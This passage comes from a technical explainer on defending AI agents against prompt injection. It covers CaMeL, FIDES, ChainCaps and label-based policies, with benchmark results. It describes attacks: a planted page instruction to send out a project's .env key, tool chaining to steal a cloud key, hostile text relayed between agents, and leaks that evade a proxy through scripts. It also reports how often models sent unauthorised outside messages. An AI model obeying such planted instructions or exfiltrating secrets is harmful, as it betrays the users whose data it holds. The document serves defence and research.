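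A host should therefore ask for approval less often and show more detail when it does. It could let the assistant fetch forecasts freely and require approval only before the assistant sends data out, spends money or changes a shared record. The approval prompt should then show the full recipient and content, which Cursor's dialog did not do in the calculator attack.

Telling an agent its limits in advance also helps. In another experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents an email thread with one request that the user had authorised and another, to send an outside message, that the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed sign-off, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never sent one, and GPT-5.2 sent one in 12% of cases. The user only has to add one sentence, but this protection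 still depends on the model following the instruction.

### Blocking dangerous combinations

Permissions set separately for each tool may not prevent harm from combining tools, as in the theft of the cloud key, which used the file reader and the web request tool together. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes checking the whole chain of calls against the policies of every tool in it and rejecting the chain if it would violate any of them.

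A host could enforce a simple rule based on the lethal trifecta. Once a session has read both private data and text from strangers, the host would turn off every tool that can send data out. To protect records, it would also turn off tools that change them.

The rule would stop that theft, but it would also block a lot of legitimate work, because it treats a whole session as dangerous even when the outgoing message is unrelated to the private data. To be more selective, the software has to track which data went into each action.

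### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. It builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program that lists the tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and checks each call.

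Suppose the developer asks for a summary of the delivery-routes page, which contains the instruction to send away the project's settings:

| Step | What happens | What the planted instruction can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The planning model writes a program that fetches the page, summarises it and returns the summary | Nothing, because no model has read the page |
| Fetching | The interpreter calls the web request tool and stores the page as a value that the planning model never sees | Nothing |
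| Summarising | The quarantined model reads the page and writes a summary | The content of the summary |
| Answering | The interpreter shows the summary to the developer | What the developer believes about the routes |

The program has no step that opens .env, and the page can't add one. The page may completely fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tool for reading files. The key is safe from this attack even if both models are bad at recognising prompt injection.

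The page can still do harm through the steps already in the plan. It can put a false depot address in the summary. If the plan is to postpone Friday's deliveries when the page reports a road closure, a false report will postpone them.

If the plan includes sending an email, the page might also influence what the email contains or where it goes. CaMeL therefore attaches a record to each value. According to *SPA* (2026), this record states where the data came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the security policy. A policy could stop private data from going to an address that came from a web page.

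CaMeL's protection covers text that tools return. CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description would reach the planning model directly. It also doesn't inspect a tool's code, so a malicious weather tool could steal the .env file while carrying out a legitimate step of the plan.

Later work has also found weaknesses in CaMeL within its intended scope. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes a formally verified interpreter for agents, reports holes in CaMeL's defences. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that it is difficult to make strong guarantees about information flow because of features CaMeL inherits from Python, the language of its plans.

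### What CaMeL costs, and where it failed

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates tasks to others. They divided the tools in the AgentDojo benchmark among several specialised agents under a coordinator and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models.

Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average without CaMeL and in 0.2% when every agent used it. In all the remaining successes, one agent read hostile text as untrusted data, and the coordinator then pasted that text into its request to the next agent. The next agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the attacker's words as instructions.

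The researchers fixed this weakness with multi-CaMeL, which gives agents two communication channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data that is hidden from the receiving agent's planning model. With this change, no attack succeeded.

Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which without CaMeL had obeyed the attacker in 36.1% and 24.6% of cases. Claude Fable 5 had done so in only 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 in none. CaMeL is still useful for newer models because its restriction on new actions holds even when an attacker finds wording that fools the model. The benchmark's attacks did not adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in other tests.

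The restriction makes agents less useful. On 112 tasks from a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before it has seen any. The researchers had to add a full specification of the output to every tool's description, which ordinary agents don't need. Some tasks are also hard to plan in advance. If the developer asks her assistant to install a program by following an online guide, the steps are in the guide, which the planning model hasn't read. CaMeL would stop a hostile guide like the one in AIR's test from adding steps, but it would also stop an honest guide from supplying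 the steps the installation needs.

### FIDES: labels that travel with data

FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes along but keeps track of the data it has read. Each piece of data has two labels. An integrity label states whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label states who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result receives the stricter label of each kind. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only people allowed to read both may read a summary of the two:

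{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against the policies. One policy allows consequential actions, such as sending a message or changing a record, only if untrusted data has not influenced the decision. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. In the developer's case, sending the key to the attacker's address would violate both policies, because the order to send it came from an untrusted page and the attacker is not permitted to read .env.

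Labels alone would make the assistant nearly useless, because reading one outside page would make its whole context untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the page as a variable. The planning model receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the text.

Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on what a page says. FIDES can then have a quarantined model answer a question about the page in a fixed form, such as yes or no to whether it reports a closure on the northern route. An attacker could make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction to send a file. Whoever writes the policy decides whether an answer this short is safe enough to act on.

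### How much work FIDES still gets done

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded against an agent with policy checks, after the researchers excluded a few cases that they judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly. FIDES without the checks let 21 attacks through, so hiding the text was not enough by itself. The table gives the share of harmless tasks that each agent completed:

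| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES regained much of the performance lost to the policy checks, except on travel tasks, where the policies already allowed most of the necessary tools and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is also how an attacker would take it over.

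The perfect security score depended on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company would have to decide which data to trust without knowing how it will be attacked. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and it doesn't prevent every indirect leak. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about the secret data that influenced those calls.

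The choice of policy can greatly affect how many harmless tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used a separate enforcement system to apply two policies on AgentDojo. Under FIDES's policy, 0.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 33.2% of harmless tasks. Under a policy based on where each piece of data came from, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of the tasks. With only AgentDojo's built-in defence, the agent completed 83.7%, but 14.1% of attacks succeeded.

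### Label creep

Strict labels tend to spread, because everything that sensitive data touches gets labeled sensitive too, a problem researchers call label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) examined whether a company could avoid label creep by arranging its agents differently. They simulated thousands of tasks without a language model and counted how many tool calls ended up with a sensitive label.

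Letting agents communicate directly reduced the spread of the sensitive label, and so did limiting the sensitive tools to a few agents. When four of a task's 20 calls were sensitive, the share of calls that received the label was about 5 percentage points higher with everything routed through one coordinator than with direct communication. But no arrangement stopped the spread, and more direct connections meant more traffic to monitor. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a safe way to remove labels.

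Two recent systems try to keep label checks from blocking so much of the agent's work. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and keeps only their labels. In its tests, a policy like FIDES's still stopped all 34 attack calls. But a wrong estimate could remove a label that mattered, so the protection again depends partly on a prediction. *APPA* (2026) keeps the strict labels and, when a check blocks the agent, searches for another permitted way to continue.

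### ChainCaps: a list of permitted destinations

A label such as "secret" doesn't say what the agent may do with the data. ChainCaps, by Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), instead gives each piece of data a budget, which lists the actions it may still take part in. The developer could let her assistant display the contents of .env to her but not send them over the web. If a tool t combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the output's budget B(y) is:

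B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Pass(t) is the upper limit on what the tool's output may be used for. Because the formula keeps only the permissions that all the budgets share, data can lose permissions as it moves between tools but can't gain any. In the researchers' example, an agent summarises a confidential salary spreadsheet together with public news. The agent may show the summary to the user, but ChainCaps blocks it from sending the summary over the web.

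ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so it works without changes to either. It can't determine which words in the context influenced a model's output, so it treats the output as influenced by all of them.

In tests with five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, the proxy reduced attack success rates from between 25% and 68% to between 0% and 4.8%, and the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. But it wrongly blocked 45% of a harder set of harmless tasks, or 20% when the budget for the context was reset between tasks. Most of the remaining attacks moved data in ways the proxy could not detect, for example by writing a script to run later.

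These results depend on the manifests, the files that state what each tool does and what each source's data may be used for. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack with manifests written by experts, but with naive ones it blocked only 27.3% and completed only half of the harmless tasks. Someone has to describe each tool accurately, and a malicious tool's author can't be trusted to do it. Jiang and colleagues exclude compromised servers from their claims because a server that hides what it does can defeat the policy.

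### Gaps between the defences

Products on the market focus on a narrower part of the problem. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) compared 13 MCP defences with 49 kinds of attack in *MCP-DPT*. They judged whether each defence was in a position to stop an attack, but did not measure how often it succeeded.

Eleven of the 13 addressed tool poisoning, but only one addressed memory poisoning. None addressed attacks that redirect an agent's sequence of tool calls, which CaMeL was built to stop. CaMeL and FIDES were not among the 13.

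Coverage was weak in the host, where the best product covered 38% of the attacks. It was lower still on the network connection between client and server, where one product offers some protection according to the survey's text, but three do according to its table. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that developers have put defences where tools are easiest to inspect rather than where defences could best stop an attack.

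The table below sets the measures in this section against the three ways in and the two kinds of harm. It assumes that each measure works as designed:

| Measure | Malicious tool | Compromised tool | Sound tools, tricked agent | Data poisoning | Credential theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around a local tool | Limits what its code can open | Same limits still apply | Little effect if the tools need the files | Stops code writing to memory, but not false results | Protects keys outside the sandbox |
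| Network allowlist | Blocks unapproved addresses | Misses theft through an approved service | Misses leaks through an approved service | No effect | Blocks some exfiltration, but not misuse |
| Credential broker | Hides the key from its code | Hides the key, but permitted requests still work | Hides the key, but the agent can misuse it | No effect | Stops theft of the keys it holds |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Limit what it can do with a token | Same | Limit what the agent can do | Read-only access protects records, but not the context | Limit the damage and how long it lasts |
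| User approval | Misses hidden code | Misses hidden code | Catches a harmful call if the user notices | May catch a wrong record, but rarely a false result | May catch the agent sending a key, but not code doing so |
| Rule against dangerous combinations | No effect on its code | No effect on its code | Blocks the theft in the running example | Helps only if it covers changes to records | Blocks theft through the agent's own tool calls |
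| CaMeL | Trusts its description and does not check its code | Same | Stops planted text from adding actions | Stops unplanned changes to records, but not false content | Stops planted text from fetching a key |
| FIDES | Trusts its description and does not check its code | Same | Blocks actions that break its policies | Can stop untrusted text from triggering changes, but not false content | Stops the agent sending a key to unauthorised readers |
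| ChainCaps | Does not see what its code hides | Same | Blocks uses that the data's source forbids | Helps only if budgets restrict changes to records | Blocks transfers that the proxy can see |
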